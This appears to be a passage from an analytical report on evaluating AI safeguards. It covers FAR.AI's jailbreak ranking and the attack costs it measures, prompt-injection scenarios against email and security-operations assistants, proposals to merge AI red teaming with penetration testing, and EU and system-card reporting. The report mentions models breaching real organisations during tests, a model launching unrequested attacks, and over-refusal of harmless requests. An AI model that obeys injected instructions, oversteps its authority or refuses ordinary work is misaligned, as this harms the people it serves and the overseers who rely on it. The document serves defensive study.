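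But filters that act before the model answers can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol's system let through nearly all the chemical requests, yet the model still resisted every jailbreak in that domain. OpenAI must be relying there on the model's training, checks of its reasoning or output, or both. A developer with weak filters therefore has more than one way to reach the standard, and the public report doesn't show which would be cheaper.

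The successive versions of Grok provide a partial retest. Expert combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. SpaceXAI either didn't apply its biology changes to those domains or found that they didn't work there.

FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted version before publication, so their engineers know which techniques succeeded. It also calculated how much each technique raised the success rate by comparing random combinations that included it with those that didn't. A developer could use these figures to decide which techniques to train against first.

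### The cost of too much caution

The ranking also leaves out how often a model blocks or diverts harmless requests, which matters when interpreting the 100 per cent figures for Claude Fable 5. A system that blocked every request about chemistry would do perfectly in FAR.AI's test, but a chemistry teacher couldn't use it for work. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that he once asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, and the system treated this as a biology question and passed him to a less capable model.

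Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark with more than 1,010 adversarial prompts, pairs each prompt with a similar but harmless request and reports separate scores for harmful answers and needless refusals. FAR.AI could add a score for needless refusals to its ranking. Without one, customers can't tell whether a model is well defended or just refuses too many requests, and a developer who wants to climb the ranking has an incentive to make its model refuse more.

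### Attacks that adapt

All of FAR.AI's attacks were static, meaning that the program or the expert wrote each one in advance and nobody changed it after seeing the model's reply. Real attackers can study a defence first and keep adjusting their attack until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) tested 12 published defences this way and broke most of them.

Timm and colleagues don't discuss that paper but concede the general point. They left out methods that search for a weakness by repeatedly querying the target, such as AISI's boundary point jailbreaking, because running them for every model and request would have cost too much. They note that these methods can be especially effective against the most robust models, where static attacks stop making progress. FAR.AI's announcement therefore calls the ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

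This is a fair defence of the results for Grok and Gemini. If simple attacks break a model for a few hundred dollars, better attacks can only lower that cost. It is a much weaker defence of the results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because the test omitted the attacks most likely to break them. According to the show notes of The Cognitive Revolution's interview, a determined expert would need weeks to break the strongest models, so FAR.AI's chief executive evidently expects such an expert to succeed.

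The recent history of GPT-5.5 is also a reason for caution. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak of the model's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration. FAR.AI later ran its 1,500 combinations on GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak.

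Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from these two results whether the fix worked or FAR.AI's static attacks were too weak to find what AISI's experts could. Even at $1,000 an hour, six hours of an expert's time would cost $6,000, well below the $14,200 that FAR.AI gives as a lower bound for the companies' newer models. That bound may therefore be far too high for expert attackers.

### How well a price measures the remaining risk

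The dollar figures include only fees for using the models, not the expert's time or the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit, so a beginner would have to spend more. A skilled attacker would spend less. Of the 500 expert combinations, 77 per cent were universal in at least one domain on Grok, compared with 6.3 per cent of the random ones. Anyone with the expert's list would probably succeed on the first or second attempt.

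Account bans could raise the price of a jailbreak, but Gleave thinks they are currently weak because resellers make it easy to get another account. He proposes a minimum deposit, which would make each lost account more expensive without requiring users to prove their identity.

Even a reliable price would have to be compared with what the attacker can afford. A price of $14,200 might stop a lone amateur, but not a ransomware gang or a state. The harm a successful attacker could do also differs between domains. FAR.AI's price is useful for comparing models, but it is only one factor in residual risk.

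FAR.AI emphasises that the risk to the public also depends on the weakest model an attacker can reach. Somebody whom Claude refuses can try Grok, so improving the best safeguards further would do little for public safety until the others catch up. But FAR.AI left out open models, and Gleave says FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break one. A determined attacker may prefer a less capable open model, so a ranking of four closed models gives an incomplete picture of the cheapest route.

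Barton-Cooper and Gleave disclose that FAR.AI runs pre-release tests for developers. This work may give it ties to some of the companies it ranks, although it has published its methods in detail.

The July results are also getting old. FAR.AI promised to update the ranking with each major release but does not appear to have announced a later edition, and all four companies have since released newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes that model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but this is OpenAI's own claim. The security company F5 uses a different method, and its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* place Grok 4.7 third, ahead of Claude Opus 5. SpaceXAI may have fixed some of the weaknesses FAR.AI found, or F5 may just be measuring something else. But iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, in December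 2026 results from Gray Swan's tracker, safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened when an attacker persisted.

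## Proposals to bring AI red teaming and penetration testing together

CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent worked because its team could exploit ordinary software as well as hijack a model. Two proposals would make it normal to combine these skills. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red teaming is a specialised form of the red teaming that security teams have done for decades. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) redefines what a penetration tester has to show when the target contains AI. Both papers make arguments about method, and neither group tested a system to support its proposal.

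### Two groups of testers that rarely meet

Most of Sinha's group work at Carnegie Mellon University, and three of them also wrote the 2024 survey that warned of "security theater". The group relies on a review, largely by the same people, of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on conventional red teams. All of the AI papers but none of the conventional ones described an attack on an AI component. No AI paper reported agreeing terms with the host beforehand, scanning the target, analysing its vulnerabilities or exploiting ordinary software.

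Some of this contrast is unsurprising, since papers on AI red teaming almost always describe attacks on AI. Published papers also don't fully reflect practice. Microsoft's team, for example, found the outdated video component by examining ordinary software. The lack of any agreement with the host is more revealing, because the two sides decide what the test covers when they make that agreement.

The main argument for merging the two practices is that attackers take the easiest route, whether the weakness is in the AI or in the software around it. A system can be vulnerable even if each of its parts is safe alone, because the parts interact. With proper controls, engineers can also build a secure system from insecure parts. A team that tests only the model, or only the software, will miss both possibilities.

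Sinha and colleagues add that conventional red teaming has already expanded to cover the internet, cloud services and connected household devices. They expect extending its methods and institutions to AI to be faster and cheaper than building new ones.

One proposal is for AI testers to learn three things from conventional teams: threat modelling, accountability between testers and host, and the use of mature tools. According to the proposal, some jailbreak research has been criticised for ignoring easier ways to get the same material, such as a web search, and for pursuing small gains in attack success rates. Conventional teams use standard tools to clear out easy flaws before they look for complicated ones, because real attackers also start with the easy flaws. AI testers had few such tools in 2025, and most were research code that nobody maintained. Microsoft's RAMPART and similar releases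 have since filled part of that gap.

Conventional teams would have to learn new skills in return. Sinha and colleagues advise them to consult psychologists about mental harm and chemists or virologists about weapons, and to offer recovery services to testers who have to read disturbing material.

### What the host and the testers owe each other

Before a conventional security test, the testers and the organization being tested agree on *rules of engagement*, which set out the scope, permitted methods, safeguards and reporting. Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to adopt such rules, and they assign duties to both sides.

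The host should:

- define the scope, the attackers of concern and the evidence it needs to plan repairs
- give legal protection to people who test in good faith
- let testers publish weaknesses after a grace period
- settle who will coordinate disclosure, and keep the testers informed of progress.

The red team should:

- use its experience to help draft the rules
- give priority to the host's goals and stay within the agreed bounds
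- follow the disclosure policy when it reports weaknesses
- ask about progress if the host is responsible for disclosure.

When reporting a weakness, the red team demonstrates it and makes a fair case for how serious it is, and the host works with the team on a remedy. Sinha and colleagues give an example of what can happen when warnings don't reach other developers. OpenAI patched the weakness that let researchers extract training data from ChatGPT, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

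The duty to put the host's goals first could lead a red team to run a very narrow test, as with the testers in China who received a list of banned words to check. The report should therefore include the rules of engagement, so that readers can see what the host chose to leave out.

Events in 2026 gave a more urgent reason to include them. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta breached real organisations during tests by the evaluation firm Irregular, which attributes all the breaches to one issue. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's case, a "misunderstanding" with Irregular had left the test machines with internet access, although the models had been told they had none.

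The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that a test environment can be wrong even when the written scope is correct. A report should therefore state which networks the test machines could reach, who checked this and what would have stopped the test. The commentary also argues that customers should be able to ask, months later, whether their own tests ran on a configuration that turned out to be faulty. The evaluator can answer only if it has kept a record of each configuration.

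### Weaknesses that nobody can fully patch

A small code change can often fix a conventional software flaw, but many well-known weaknesses in AI have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues cite adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make an image classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers have studied them for more than a decade and made little progress.

Conventional security has a few problems like this. Spectre is a class of flaws in modern processors that experts believe no general patch can fix. The Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the networks that make up the internet, is insecure by design but too entrenched to replace. The industry responds to such flaws by patching particular exploits where it can, making attacks harder and adding other layers of defence.

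Sinha and colleagues recommend a similar approach to AI and borrow a way of recording weaknesses from two public catalogues. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of weakness, such as the request forgery in Microsoft's video case. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) lists specific flaws in particular products, such as one in a certain version of FFmpeg. An AI report could similarly name an unpatchable weakness as a class and record each specific case separately.

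For the email assistant, the class would be indirect prompt injection, and the specific case would be that the assistant can forward mail outside the firm without approval. The firm can fix the specific case within days, but the class will probably remain unsolved for years. A report that separates the two makes it harder for anyone to claim that the firm has "fixed prompt injection".

Sinha and colleagues don't explain how different two attacks must be to count as separate cases. If every new wording counted as a separate case, the catalogue would have the same problem as the total of 139 attacks from Arlington. It would be more useful to add an entry only when a different control fails, or when the same control fails for a different reason.

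Unpatchable weaknesses also complicate disclosure. Researchers usually keep a weakness secret for a few months, on the assumption that a patch will arrive by the end. Sinha and colleagues suggest longer periods and coordination among more parties, especially for open models, but they don't say what should happen if the period ends without a remedy. Publishing the controls that limit the damage would help at that point, since customers can apply those themselves.

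### Penetration without a break-in

Allahbakhsh and colleagues begin with a hypothetical assistant in a security operations centre, where staff watch for intrusions. The assistant summarises alerts, looks up information about threats and recommends a severity rating for each incident. An attacker puts instructions on a web page that the assistant will read during an investigation. The assistant follows them and downgrades a serious incident, so no analyst looks at it.

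Under Allahbakhsh and colleagues' definition, an attacker penetrates an AI system by making it behave in a way that defeats one of its operational objectives. The attack must be feasible for someone with the access and abilities set out in the threat model. Taking over a server is one of several ways to do this. The definition would also cover an attacker who makes an assistant fail at the job the organisation gave it without stealing a password or taking over a machine, although a conventional penetration test might record no compromise in that case.

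The objective has to be specific enough to test, such as "nobody may downgrade or close a serious incident without an analyst's confirmation." "The assistant should be trustworthy" is too vague. The testers then work out which of the assistant's actions affect the objective, what an attacker could influence, and what would count as failure. They first run the scenario without the attack, to check that the assistant normally gets it right, and then repeat it with the attack. The baseline needs as many trials as the attack, for reasons that Chouldechova and colleagues' criticism of jailbreak studies makes clear.

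The proposal allows five results:

- *Confirmed penetration*: the attack defeats an objective, with enough evidence to support the claim.
- *Conditional penetration*: it does so only with certain settings or permissions.
- *Behavioural susceptibility*: the attacker changes what the system does, but no objective fails.
- *Non-security failure*: the system goes wrong, but the testers find no feasible attack that causes it.
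- *No penetration observed*: the scenarios tested did not defeat an objective.

This is better than a simple split between success and failure. If the email assistant follows a hidden instruction but the approval rule stops the message, the model has a problem but the system has still worked. An attack success rate could count that as a success or a failure, depending on how success is defined.

The definition also leaves out some important cases. Microsoft's distressed chatbot user was not an attacker, so a harmful reply to that person would be a non-security failure, which Allahbakhsh and colleagues would leave to quality assurance. They list "agentic misalignment" among the routes to penetration, but their definition requires an adversary, so it excludes GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks, which happened without anyone manipulating the model. Sinha and colleagues compare a misaligned model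 to a disloyal employee, which is probably a better starting point for tests of misaligned models. Their 2025 view that such models seemed to pose very little risk now looks out of date.

### Using four layers to locate a fix

Allahbakhsh and colleagues sort controls into four layers. The examples in the last column apply their scheme to the email assistant.

| Layer | Question for the tester | Possible control in the email assistant |
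|---|---|---|
| Resource | Can an attacker take over the accounts, servers or data? | Limit which mailboxes the assistant can open |
| Influence | Can outside content steer the model? | Keep incoming mail separate from the user's instructions |
| Behavioural | Can the model act beyond its authority? | Check every action that sends data out of the firm |
| Objective | Can bad behaviour still defeat the system's purpose? | Require an employee to approve the message after seeing the original request |

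A tester can follow an attack through the layers and ask at each one what should have stopped it. In the email attack, the resource layer may have held, since nobody stole a password. The influence layer failed when the model treated an outsider's text as an instruction, and the behavioural layer failed when the software sent the contract without a check. The firm could repair either layer, but a check in ordinary software is more dependable than relying on a model to recognise every hidden instruction.

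The layers also make it easier to see when a fix is too narrow. Blocking one malicious phrase does little if the model still treats other outside text as authoritative. Restricting the assistant's tools limits the damage, but outsiders can still influence the assistant. Human reviewers may catch a bad action without learning why the assistant proposed it. Allahbakhsh and colleagues recommend controls along the whole path, but a firm with a limited budget would still need to know which one to build first.

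The scheme is less precise than it looks in the table. Allahbakhsh and colleagues put human confirmation in the behavioural layer in one passage and in the objective layer in another, so two testers could file the same repair under different layers. The layer is useful for finding gaps, but an engineer also needs the names of the component and the person responsible for it. The ECB's repair plans already require the person's name.

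They are more careful about human approval. They want testers to treat it as a control that can fail, because the AI often decides what the human sees. Approval is strongest when the person has independent evidence, knows where the information came from, and has the time and authority to refuse.

### The case for separate institutions

Some researchers and companies think AI is fundamentally different from ordinary software. According to Sinha and colleagues, people who hold this view want separate centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws and separate bounty programmes with their own rules. They fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly.

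One reason for a dedicated centre is that a flaw in one company's AI often exists in another's too. In *Position*, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues point to jailbreaks that transfer between providers, and call for better ways to send a report to everyone it affects. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that existing programmes for software vulnerabilities don't always accept such reports.

Sinha and colleagues reply that even if the systems differ in kind, their vulnerabilities do not, because attackers exploit whatever is easiest. This argument is convincing for attacks like CAISI's, which a team with only AI or only software expertise could not have fully understood. It is less convincing when a chatbot gives bad advice to a grieving user, because there is no attacker and a security team may have little idea what a good reply would be.

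The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. FLARE-AI uses a report form designed for AI flaws but can send the reports to CERT/CC, which also handles flaws in ordinary software. Existing institutions can handle AI reports if people who understand AI help to write and judge them. Sinha and colleagues work at the university that hosts CERT/CC, which may make them more inclined to build on existing institutions, but that doesn't weaken the practical argument.

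### Red teaming the whole organisation

Majumdar and colleagues also want AI testers to learn from cybersecurity, but they would find merging two technical specialties too narrow. They think both security and AI teams have reduced red teaming to an adversarial exercise, when its original purpose was to challenge an organisation's assumptions.

They propose red teaming at three levels. *Micro-level* red teaming examines the model. *Macro-level* red teaming examines the system through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the team asks whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never do. At retirement, it asks what happens to the stored data and to people who still depend on the system. *Meta-level* red teaming examines how the technology, the organisation and its surroundings affect one another, including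 slow changes in users' habits and in jobs.

Lawyers, managers, ethicists and experts in the subject would take part alongside engineers. Before launch, the organisation would know about the risks they raised, though it would not have to address all of them.

Earlier cases support part of this argument. Managers at the organisation CISA tested had accepted the risk of an outdated server, and Microsoft traces its most expensive safety failures to design decisions that nobody questioned. Attacking a finished model would not have revealed either cause.

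But Majumdar and colleagues offer no example of an organisation that has worked this way, and it is hard to see when such an exercise would end. A test with a deadline can't also measure AI's effect on employment. A workable compromise is to limit the scope of the red-team assessment but trace the causes of failures further back. If the email assistant forwards a contract, the testers should ask why nobody noticed the gap in the approval rule during design, but they needn't study the future of office work.

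They also acknowledge that cybersecurity methods may not transfer well, because AI systems behave probabilistically and affect people in complicated ways. This caveat applies to both proposals.

### Where conventional practice strains

Scope, threat models, evidence and named remedies carry over from penetration testing to AI with little change. Results are harder to reproduce, because a prompt injection may work in one trial and fail in the next, while a software exploit will often work every time under the same conditions. Allahbakhsh and colleagues therefore want reports to record the success rate, the model's settings, the documents it retrieved and the tools it could use.

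Conventional testers already have some experience of results that vary between attempts. When CISA's team sent phishing emails to 13 employees, one person ran the files, and nobody would treat that result as a fixed property of the organisation. The unsolved problem is how much evidence is enough to justify action. Allahbakhsh and colleagues suggest that a low success rate can be enough when the possible harm is severe, but they leave the thresholds to future research. They also consider existing severity scores, such as CVSS, unsuited to these findings. A better score would reflect how reliably the attack works, what the AI has authority to do, whether its actions are reversible and how well people supervise it.

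The causes of flaws can also be harder to establish in a model. Many software flaws come from a particular mistake, such as a missing check on input, but testers of a model often see only its inputs and outputs. Sinha and colleagues note that closed software can be equally opaque, so the difference is one of degree. A report can separate the causes that testers have confirmed from those they suspect. Testers can usually find out why the surrounding software let a model act, even if they never learn why the model obeyed one message and ignored another.

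Disagreement about what counts as harm may be the hardest problem. A bank and its testers agree that nobody should steal customers' money. For AI, *Revisiting AI Red Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes deciding what counts as a failure or a harm as "still deeply subjective". Judges at the DEF CON exercise on OLMo worked all weekend to assess the reports by hand.

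Allahbakhsh and colleagues recommend writing the objectives before the test, which prevents arguments afterwards about whether a result counts. This also gives a great deal of power to whoever writes them. If a firm's only objective for a chatbot is to keep its data confidential, the testers could find that it humiliates disabled customers and still report no penetration. Majumdar and colleagues' advice to involve the people a system affects is most useful when the firm is deciding what counts as a failure.

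### One finding written in two ways

The following finding is invented, as are all its numbers. It concerns the email assistant whose approval rule did not cover forwarded messages. A red team that cared mainly about the exploit might write:

> **Prompt injection leads to data theft (critical).** The red team used a new technique to hide instructions in an email to an employee. The assistant followed them and forwarded a confidential contract to an outside address. The attack succeeded in 12 of 50 trials. The firm should make the model more resistant to prompt injection.

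This shows that the problem is real. The success rate is 24 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 14 to 37 per cent. But if the firm responds by blocking the new technique, the next attacker could hide the instructions in another way. "More resistant" also gives the engineers no specific task and no way to know when they have finished.

A more useful version would read:

- *Objective*: no confidential document leaves the firm without an employee's approval.
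- *Threat model*: an outsider who can send email to staff but has no account at the firm.
- *Rules of engagement*: the red team used a copy of the mail system with fake contracts. Before starting, it confirmed that the copy could send mail only to addresses the team controlled.
- *Weakness*: indirect prompt injection (class); forwarding without approval (specific case).
- *Failed control*: the approval rule covered new messages and replies but not forwarded ones. The model also obeyed the hidden instructions in some trials, for reasons the team could not establish.
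- *Fix location*: the software that sends mail. The mail team changed it so that every message to an outside address needs approval.
- *Retest*: the attack succeeded in 12 of 50 trials before the fix and in none of 50 afterwards. The second set included variants of the original email. In 11 of those trials the assistant still tried to forward the contract, but the approval rule held the message.
- *Residual risk*: for attacks of this kind, the success rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. The model remains open to hidden instructions, and an employee may approve a harmful message. The head of IT has accepted this risk until the next change to the model or the mail software, which will trigger another retest.

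The retest is good evidence that the fix worked. If the true success rate had stayed at 24 per cent, the chance of 50 failures in a row would have been about one in a million. In Allahbakhsh and colleagues' terms, the finding has changed from a confirmed penetration to a behavioural susceptibility.

The remaining 6 per cent is the upper bound on the success rate after 50 failed attempts, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, an attacker who sent 20 independent messages would have about a 71 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The true rate may well be far lower, and the firm has better ways to find out than sending more emails.

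For example, the retest exercised the approval rule in only 11 of its 50 trials, because the model did not try to forward the contract in the other 39. The rule held all 11 times, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 24 per cent. The testers could replace the model with a simple program that always tries to forward the contract, and run it a thousand times. If the rule held each time, the upper bound would fall to about 0.3 per cent for the kinds of message they tried. An engineer could also read the code to confirm that no outgoing message can avoid the rule.

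Later updates could undo the repair. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends periodic red teaming to check whether changes to a system have introduced new weaknesses or damaged working safeguards. After every update to the mail software, this firm could automatically run the program that always tries to forward a contract. A new version of the model would also need testing with fresh prompt injections, since it might obey them more often and send employees many more requests for approval.

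Neither kind of test would show how employees handle those requests. The testers refused every one during the retest, but a busy employee might approve some without reading them. Microsoft's red team got past human approval more consistently than it got past any other control, so the firm should next send test requests to real employees and count how many they approve.

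## What the EU Code of Practice and developers' system cards report

A firm that tests its own email assistant can keep the report private, but the developer of a model with millions of users also has to satisfy regulators, customers and the public, who need different amounts of detail. In the European Union, developers can now give the regulator a full report and publish a summary.

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten safety and security commitments to help developers meet these duties. Under the seventh, a developer writes a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Code is voluntary, and developers may show in other ways that they comply with the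 Act. The Commission says signatories will have a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty.

### What goes into a Model Report

The report covers *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale dangers that come from the abilities of the most advanced models. Every signatory has to consider four of them: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and manipulation of large numbers of people. The main requirements are:

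| Measure | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| 7.1 | How the model works and should behave, and how its versions differ in risks and safeguards |
| 7.2 | Why the remaining risk is acceptable, what would undermine that reasoning, and how the developer decided to go ahead |
| 7.3 | All relevant test results, how testers ran and scored each test, samples of inputs and outputs, and every safety mitigation with its limitations |
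| 7.4 | Available reports from external evaluators, and why the developer chose those evaluators or had none |
| 7.5 | Developments that change the wider risks, such as a more efficient training technique |
| 7.6 | Updates when the case for accepting the risk weakens, and at least every six months for the most capable models, with some exceptions |

The information required by Measure 7.3 would settle many arguments about attack success rates. The developer has to explain how hard testers worked to bring out the model's full abilities, and what access and resources they had. It also has to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model's full abilities, so the AI Office can see how much the safeguards reduce the risk.

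The developer must supply at least five inputs and outputs from each relevant test, sampled at random so that it can't choose only flattering ones. Five samples can show what a test was like, but they can't confirm a low failure rate. If one output in a hundred were harmful, five samples would include a harmful one only about 5 per cent of the time. If the AI Office asks for more samples, the developer must provide enough of them.

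Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires tests by independent external evaluators, with two exceptions. One is for models that are at least as safe as a model the developer has already assessed. The other is for developers that searched early but could not appoint anyone qualified. These developers must treat the missing tests as a source of extra uncertainty. An evaluator counts as independent only if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. According to Appendix 3.4, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests.

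### Strong on residual risk, weaker on repairs

Measure 3.2 of the Code requires some open-ended testing for "unexpected behaviours", which gives testers a reason to look beyond known attacks, but no measure requires them to find new exploits.

The Code is strongest on residual risk. Measure 7.2 requires a developer to justify the remaining risk in detail and describe the foreseeable conditions in which the justification would fail, so reporting that testers found nothing serious is not enough. Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin that allows for tests that underestimated the model and safeguards that attackers get around. If a new jailbreak undermines the justification, Measure 7.6 requires an update.

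The Code is weaker on causes and repairs. Measure 7.3 covers the limitations of each mitigation, and Appendix 3.3 requires tests of whether mitigations work as planned and whether anyone has circumvented them. But the ECB expects banks to give a root cause, a responsible person and a completion date for each red-team finding, and the Code doesn't require these of developers. Nor does it require them to report a retest. Measure 9.2 requires a root-cause analysis after a serious incident, which must cover any safeguards that failed. A developer may therefore have to explain a safeguard's failure more fully if it happens after release than if it happens in testing, when the safeguard is easier to repair.

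The chapter also covers models, not the systems that other firms build with them. Developers should consider the surrounding software where they can foresee it, and Measure 10.1 requires them to keep a description of how their model fits into AI systems. But the email assistant's faulty approval rule was the firm's own mistake, and the leak of one contract is not a systemic risk, so a Model Report would not normally mention the incident.

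### What the regulator and the public receive

Under Measure 7.7, developers must send the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, unredacted except where national security law requires otherwise. The AI Office may allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the developer acts in good faith and immediately sends an interim report. The interim report must give the reasons for accepting the risk but need not include the full test results, so the public could be using the model before the AI Office has seen those results.

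The public gets much less information. Under Measure 10.2, developers publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary describes the results and safeguards in general terms. Developers may remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and in practice they make the first decision about what to remove.

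The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to a model or have a model recalled (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). For models already on the market in August 2025, enforcement begins in August 2027 (AICEP, Portugal's trade agency, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*). The Commission enforces the Act and not the Code, so a developer that departs from the Code has not necessarily broken the law. Following the Code is also not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act.

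A regulator with an unredacted report still needs people who can check it. The AI Office has hired a consortium led by FAR.AI to monitor how AI might make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats more accessible. SecureBio (2026), a member of the consortium, is developing the biological tests, which could reduce the AI Office's dependence on developers' own figures. However, FAR.AI also tests models for developers before release, so the AI Office should find out whether any of the models it wants checked come from those developers.

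### The system card for Claude Opus 5.5

A *system card* is a developer's public account of how it tested a model. It is separate from any Model Report the developer gives to the AI Office, and the developer chooses what to include. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the day it released the model. Many readers will probably read only the executive summary, which reports both good and bad results.

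Anthropic judges that Opus 5.5 could help people make known chemical or biological weapons but not novel ones, and gives it the same biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Its cyber safeguards are about as robust as those of Fable 5.1, and Anthropic found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak. In multi-turn conversations, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. It also gave harmful replies to single requests slightly more often, mainly about illegal substances.

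Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the safeguards it adds in production. The model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It also helped most often with harmless and dual-use security tasks, so both results may come from a general tendency to help.

In every prompt injection test that Anthropic reports, Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were independent and representative, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 per cent. In Gray Swan's more general test, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent against Opus 5, down from 5.5 per cent against Opus 4.8. Anthropic also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious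 instructions in at least some situations. Its launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), describes the model as "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection", which is a stronger claim than the summary's "about as well or better".

### The card as a red-team report

In the executive summary, Anthropic uses "novel" to describe what the model might produce, such as a new weapon, not the attacks testers used against it. The summary describes jailbreaks by severity, which is more useful to an executive deciding whether to release the model.

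The summary identifies the subjects on which the model did worse, but not which controls failed. A company that builds a product on Opus 5.5 would know to test it with surveillance requests, but it wouldn't know whether the model had complied with them because of its training or because a filter was missing.

Many of the protections are outside the model. Anthropic sends most cybersecurity tasks to the older Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). It has also added a classifier that checks a coding agent's actions before they run, and an open-source sandbox that isolates the agent to limit the damage it can do. Controls outside the model are sensible when the model itself refuses less. But Opus 5.5's better prompt injection results may not apply to cybersecurity work, because those tasks will often go to Opus 4.8,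 which did worse than Opus 5 in Gray Swan's test.

Anthropic's statement on residual risk, that it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, means little without a definition of "critical" and details of the search. Anthropic has also set a "temporarily wider" safety margin against jailbreaks while it tries to make its classifiers block fewer harmless requests. When it narrows the margin, some attacks that now fail may start to work, so the September results could soon be out of date. Someone should then repeat the attacks. The Code treats a model with different safeguards as a different version, and it would also require an updated Model Report if a change undermined the original justification.

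Anthropic refers readers to its August *Risk Report* (2026) for the danger that the model itself might act against people's interests, and still considers the risk of catastrophic harm low. The report breaks the argument into numbered claims and has a section on its limitations, including the possibility that the models have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes. This is much closer to the justification Measure 7.2 requires than a list of test scores would be.

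Anthropic's claim about prompt injection covers only the tests that "we report." If a developer ran ten tests and its new model did worse on two, the developer could omit those two and truthfully say that the model did as well or better on every test it reported. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, and it included several results that make Opus 5.5 look worse than its predecessor. A signatory must give the AI Office all results relevant to systemic risk, but the public has no assurance of seeing them all.

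Outside testers provide a partial check on developers' claims. METR and Frontier Design were among those who tested Opus 5.5 before release, and external tests supported Anthropic's conclusion that the model is far from replacing the company's researchers. This finding doesn't show how well the model's safeguards resist jailbreaks.

### Separate results for each configuration

The research organisation GovAI makes seven recommendations in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a 2026 report that has not been formally peer reviewed. GovAI wants developers to use shared benchmarks, break down results by type of biological risk, and report how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs when they do. The third recommendation is to report separately on each major *deployment configuration*, meaning the model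 and the safeguards that a particular group of users encounters.

One model can have several configurations. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two are the same model with different safeguards. Opus 5.5 is available from Anthropic and through three other companies' cloud services. One safeguard, which makes the model harder to copy, applies only to Anthropic API accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026.

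An average across configurations can be very misleading. Suppose 95 per cent of requests go through a public chatbot, where 0.5 per cent of attacks succeed, and the other 5 per cent go through a service with fewer filters, where 20 per cent succeed. The usage-weighted average is about 1.5 per cent, but an attacker who can access the second service will use it. Anthropic's results for Opus 4.8 show a similar spread. VentureBeat reports that single prompt injection attempts in a coding environment succeeded 7.03 per cent of the time without safeguards and 2.09 per cent with them. In the browser, the rate without safeguards was over 30 per cent.

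### Counting the harmless requests

GovAI also wants developers to publish the *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless requests that safeguards block by mistake. Even a small change in this rate can affect many people because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives a million biology requests, of which 100 are malicious:

| | Malicious requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
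|---|---|---|
| Looser filter (catches 95%, wrongly blocks 0.5%) | 95 | about 5,000 |
| Stricter filter (catches 99%, wrongly blocks 2%) | 99 | about 20,000 |

The stricter filter stops four more malicious requests and blocks about 15,000 more harmless ones. This may be worthwhile if one successful malicious request could help somebody start an epidemic, but not if the requested information is in a textbook. FAR.AI's ranking, for example, leaves out the second column.

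The figure also depends on the harmless requests in the test. A filter might rarely interrupt the general public but constantly interrupt virologists, so developers should test with requests from both groups. They should also separate refusals by the model from blocks by a classifier, because engineers need to know which of the two stopped a request. Anthropic reports in its summary that Opus 5.5 "rarely over-refused benign requests" in its standard evaluations. In the paragraph on cyber safeguards, it acknowledges that the classifiers' false-positive rate needs to come down but doesn't give the rate.

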